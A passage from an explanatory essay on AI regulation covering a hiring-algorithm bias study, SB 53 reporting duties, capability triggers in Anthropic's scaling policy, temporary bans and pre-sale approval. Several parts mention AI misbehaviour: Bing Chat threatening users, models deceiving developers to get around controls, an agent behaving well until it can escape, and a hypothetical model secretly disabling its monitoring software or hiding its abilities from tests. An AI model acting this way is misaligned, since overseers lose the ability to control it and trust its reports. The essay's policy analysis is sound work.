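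Helberg's connections don't make the claim false, but "massive" is too vague a standard for anyone to meet. In testimony to Congress, Brody (2024), of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had already supplied a 43-page appendix on discriminatory algorithms and exploitative data practices, with 255 footnotes. A long list of examples shows that the problem exists, but researchers need companies' data to measure how common it is.

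For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such data from pymetrics, a company whose software judges job applicants by how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software recommended against 42% of the applications for a position, and employers typically rejected those applicants.

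American officials look for discrimination by dividing the percentage of one group that an employer selects by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. A ratio below 0.8 may prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it seemed to pass. An earlier study by the company's researchers had used such totals and found no problem.

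But American guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and totals can hide large differences. Suppose one job accepts 40% of Black applicants and another accepts 70%, while both accept 60% of white applicants. If equal numbers apply to each job, the combined ratio is 0.92, even though the ratio for the first job is only 0.67. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed it.

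This is the kind of large-scale evidence that Helberg said was missing, but only 40% of applicants stated their race, the data come from one company and predate today's language models, and failing the test does not prove unlawful discrimination. The study was possible because pymetrics provided its data without any right to edit or veto the results. Few outsiders get such access, so a lack of evidence about other hiring systems may only mean that no independent researcher has examined them.

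### Biases in the available evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence about AI is systematically biased, so a government that acts only on that evidence will neglect some harms. The bias arises partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

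Researchers also study what they can measure. They can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group and check that the training worked. They have much more difficulty detecting the subtler associations that remain, which may influence how the model describes people. Researchers in a few rich countries may overlook problems elsewhere, such as discrimination by caste in India. The harms missed in these ways are mostly the ones that concern rights critics.

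The evidence on catastrophe has a different gap, because a system can work well for a long time before it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues write that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence than they appear. If every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still be

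0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or about two in five. Several years without an AI catastrophe are similarly poor evidence that the yearly risk is very low, and they reveal even less about systems more powerful than any in use.

Industry money may affect the evidence too. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. They also criticise an article that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policies, because five of the seventeen researchers who wrote it had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That criticism is fair, but it does not refute the article. Bommasani and two co-authors of the hiring study were among the seventeen, and they later produced the sort of evidence they had asked for.

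Scientists' standards of evidence can add to the delay. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, considers it appropriate to guard mainly against false positives in pure science, where a false positive misleads other researchers but a missed effect injures nobody. In research that affects people's welfare, however, a missed effect may leave them exposed to harm. A legislator would be wrong to read "no significant effect" as "safe", even if the scientist who reported it followed the profession's rules.

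Almost all of these biases make harm look smaller than it is, but some make it look larger. Journalists prefer to report striking failures over ordinary successes, and organisations that exist to warn about AI have a reason to find danger. A biased record is therefore a good reason to distrust a low estimate of p or L, but it does not show how much higher the true value is. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing limits on what developers may do, but not postponing rules that would make them produce the missing evidence.

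## Can a ban be tied to evidence that comes before the harm?

Lawmakers who distrust forecasts of catastrophe but do not want to wait for victims can write rules that respond to evidence as it appears. They could require companies to produce the evidence, decide in advance what measurement would trigger a halt, ban a technology for a limited time, or require developers to prove safety first. These designs differ mainly in who decides and on what evidence.

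### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. They argue that it is never a good reason to postpone process regulation, because governments use such rules to get the understanding they lack.

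Casper and colleagues propose fifteen process rules, which would apply whatever the danger turns out to be. Developers would register their most advanced systems, commission independent risk assessments, document how to shut a system down and report serious incidents. Courts could compare one company's safety documents with its competitors'. Companies now have an incentive not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. A duty to keep records would remove that incentive.

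Industry may fear that such records will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that any such bans will happen because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should never protect itself from information. This is convincing, but "never" is a little strong, because reviewing the reports takes work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that running the federal system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it says the benefits are probably far greater.

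The California report, which scholars wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, counts simulations, theory and comparisons with past cases as evidence. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive harm. But that prediction, like predictions about asteroids, relies on physics that has no counterpart for AI. The report recommends a system that requires developers to report harmful events and allows users to do so. The system would start with a short list of harms and expand as officials learned more. The report warns that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines.

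Newsom signed a law along these lines on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
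- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

All covered developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

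Under this law, the company assesses its own risks and sends the results to the state. Officials have no power to stop a model. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the higher bracket.

SB 53 also defines incidents mostly by documented harm. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over the model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophe, which generally means one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

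The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar incident would have to be reported only if it fell under that last heading, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. A law meant to give early warning could therefore miss many incidents that point to later harm. The public will learn less than the state does, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

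Rights critics object that process rules leave present victims without a remedy. The California report concedes in general terms that "transparency alone will not rectify these harms". SB 53 does even less for people like Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, because it concerns only catastrophes. Defenders of process rules can argue that better records will support later lawsuits and bans, but those would mostly help future victims. Catastrophic-risk advocates object that a company can file every document on time and still build the system they fear.

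### A trigger set in advance

A *capability trigger* is a test result or other measurement, chosen beforehand, at which development or release must stop. It can appeal both to those who want to act before anyone is hurt and to those who want evidence before anything is stopped. AI companies voluntarily adopted such triggers in their safety frameworks. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the usual formula: if a model "has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the company will delay the model if necessary.

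Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Some of the company's former commitments became recommendations for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

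The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". ITIF makes a similar case against a unilateral American ban. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but such evidence will be rare in a close race. If this argument is right, only a government or an agreement among developers could supply a reliable trigger, since no single company can.

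One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. The company can reach it in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company might "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, on a trend likely to accelerate further. Doubling has a specific meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two years of such progress in one year would be a gain of

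9 × 9 = 81 times

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

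Meeting the threshold did not halt development. Anthropic's policy instead calls for measures such as ambitious security research, outside review of its risk reports, and logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether development continues. The board and a separate trust must also approve continuing if the case for it relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

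A good reason to act on expected progress is that a trigger based on observed progress could come late. Faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a model. Anthropic warned in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

However, the November filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic also kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public assessment. These omissions matter less while a company is only tightening its own precautions than they would if a government based a ban on such forecasts.

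In September Sen. Bernie Sanders's office complained that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not "taken meaningful steps" to back up their promises to halt, but Anthropic had withdrawn its promise six months earlier. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think the withdrawal broke a commitment, while some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* question whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone.

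On either view, the company could change its own trigger. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. It also has a commercial reason not to stop development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will not slow down by itself.

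SB 53 gives company promises some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore enforces only the triggers in the developer's current framework.

A legislature could write the trigger into law and leave the measuring to an independent agency, but the agency could still miss a dangerous system. The California report explains that measurements become available at different times:

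| Measurement | When people can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Predicts danger poorly |
| Results of capability tests | After developers have built the model | The tests may be unreliable |
| Effects on the public | After release | Some of the harm may already have happened |

A trigger based on tests can prevent a model's release but not its creation, and someone might then steal the model. The report suggests using computing power only to pick out models for closer examination. Similarly, the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and a scientific panel can alert regulators to dangerous models below that threshold.

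Casper and colleagues defend using thresholds of computing power to trigger process rules, because a harmless company covered by mistake usually only has to fill in extra forms. Under a ban, the same mistake would force the company to give up its model.

### A ban with an end

A temporary ban can end on a fixed date or when certain conditions are met. A ban with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters persuade legislators to renew it, whereas a conditional ban continues until its opponents show that the technology meets the conditions.

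The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once a new department had its staff and rules, which anyone could check. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a condition more relevant to safety, "broad scientific consensus", but it is much harder to tell when that has been met.

Scientists have reached consensus on contested dangers before, including smoking and ozone depletion, after independent teams repeated one another's measurements. Consensus on AI will be harder to reach. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of a 2025 paper in Science by 20 scholars, acknowledges "striking divides in the AI community on core issues" in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Bommasani still thinks governments should create the conditions for a serious attempt, starting from the International AI Safety Report, which brought together almost 100 experts. The report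 records where those experts agree and disagree, but they were not given the power to lift a ban.

Whoever had the power to lift the ban would first have to settle whose opinion counts, how many must agree and what "safe" means. If lifting the ban required 90 votes from a panel of 100, eleven members who believe that no superintelligence can ever be safe could keep it in force forever. If most members worked for AI companies, the public would have reason to distrust a vote to end it. Governments could influence the result by choosing the panel.

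Scientists could publish a standard for a method of controlling AI, then test the method on a series of increasingly capable systems. People who disagree about the chance of extinction might still agree on the narrower question of whether the method met the standard. They probably could not agree that an unbuilt superintelligence is safe unless theory improves a great deal, because that conclusion would require extrapolating from the tested systems.

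A consensus does not end a ban by itself, as the long delay over food irradiation showed. A duty to review a ban, like the EU's for its list of AI bans, does not oblige anyone to change it. To tie a ban to evidence, a law would need to name the body that judges the evidence, set dates for its decisions and state what effect they have.

An expiry date avoids the search for consensus but creates other problems. The ban may expire before anyone has learned how to control the technology, so it needs to come with research and reporting duties. Developers could also spend the pause buying chips and designing a larger model, so the first system after the ban might be a bigger jump than any before it. And if legislators kept renewing the ban out of habit, it would become permanent without anyone having argued that it should.

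### Proof of safety before sale

In drug approval, the manufacturer has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. The US Congress introduced this requirement in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people the year before.

The rule later protected against a harm that had not yet come to light. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the government's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and would not approve the drug. She did not have to prove it was dangerous. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

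Anthropic recommends something similar for the AI industry, although it does not commit to the full standard unless others adopt it. At each capability threshold, the developer would have to make a "strong argument" for safety, and outside bodies would ideally judge whether it was adequate. For models that automate AI research, the argument would have to address theft by foreign states, misuse by the company's own staff, including its chief executive, and dangerous goals in the model itself. Anthropic warns that by then AI may be doing much of the safety analysis and could manipulate the evidence, a problem that drug regulators do not face.

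Drug trials also produce statistics that AI developers cannot easily match. Suppose that a medicine causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000. The chance that 3,000 patients would all take it without one is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so after such a trial the regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. A company could test hiring software in much the same way before selling it, by running it on thousands of applications and comparing the results for different groups. This would suit reliability critics, and rights critics concerned about discrimination.

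Nobody can run 3,000 trials to see whether a superintelligence escapes control, because the first failure might leave no chance to run another. Good behaviour in trials would also prove little if Michael Cohen and his co-authors are right that a sufficiently capable agent could behave well until it had a real chance to escape. A developer might then be unable to prove that even a safe system is safe, and the approval process would amount to an indefinite ban. Some people who campaign on catastrophic risk would welcome that, but legislators who chose approval as a compromise would have enacted a ban without debating one.

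The process can also approve something dangerous, since the regulator depends on evidence the developer produced. And it does little for people already harmed, particularly if products already on sale do not need approval.

### One system under four rules

Imagine a company with revenue of $2 billion that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its year goes as follows:

- *January:* the company plans the training and estimates its size.
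- *June:* training ends, and staff begin using the model for research.
- *July:* tests show that the model can break into well-defended computers.
- *August:* the model secretly disables part of the software that monitors it. Staff notice, and nobody is hurt.
- *October:* the company puts the model on sale.
- *November:* an employer uses it to screen job applicants, and it unfairly rejects a disabled woman.
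- *December:* a criminal gang sets it to attack hospitals without supervision, and 60 patients die.

| Rule | When it stops the model | How the model could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties like SB 53's | Never | The company only has to report |
| A legal limit on hacking ability, enforced by tests | July | It hides its ability or scores just below the limit |
| A two-year ban on training above 10²⁶ operations | January | The ban has expired, or the company trains a slightly smaller model |
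| Approval before training and before sale | January, if the company cannot make its case | The regulator accepts a mistaken argument |

Under the reporting duties, the state would probably learn of the August deception within 15 days of its discovery, but only if the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The legislature would then have about four months to pass a law before the hospital attack. If the approval rule covered only sales, it would stop the model in October, after the deception had taken place inside the company.

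The temporary ban stops the model earliest, but it rests on the weakest evidence because it would also stop a harmless model of the same size. The capability trigger requires direct evidence of a dangerous skill, but by July the model exists and a thief could copy it.

None of the four rules would compensate the woman the employer rejected. Stopping the model would have prevented this rejection, but the employer could have rejected her using a smaller program that might fall outside all four rules. She would need discrimination law, or a ban on using unproven software to choose employees.
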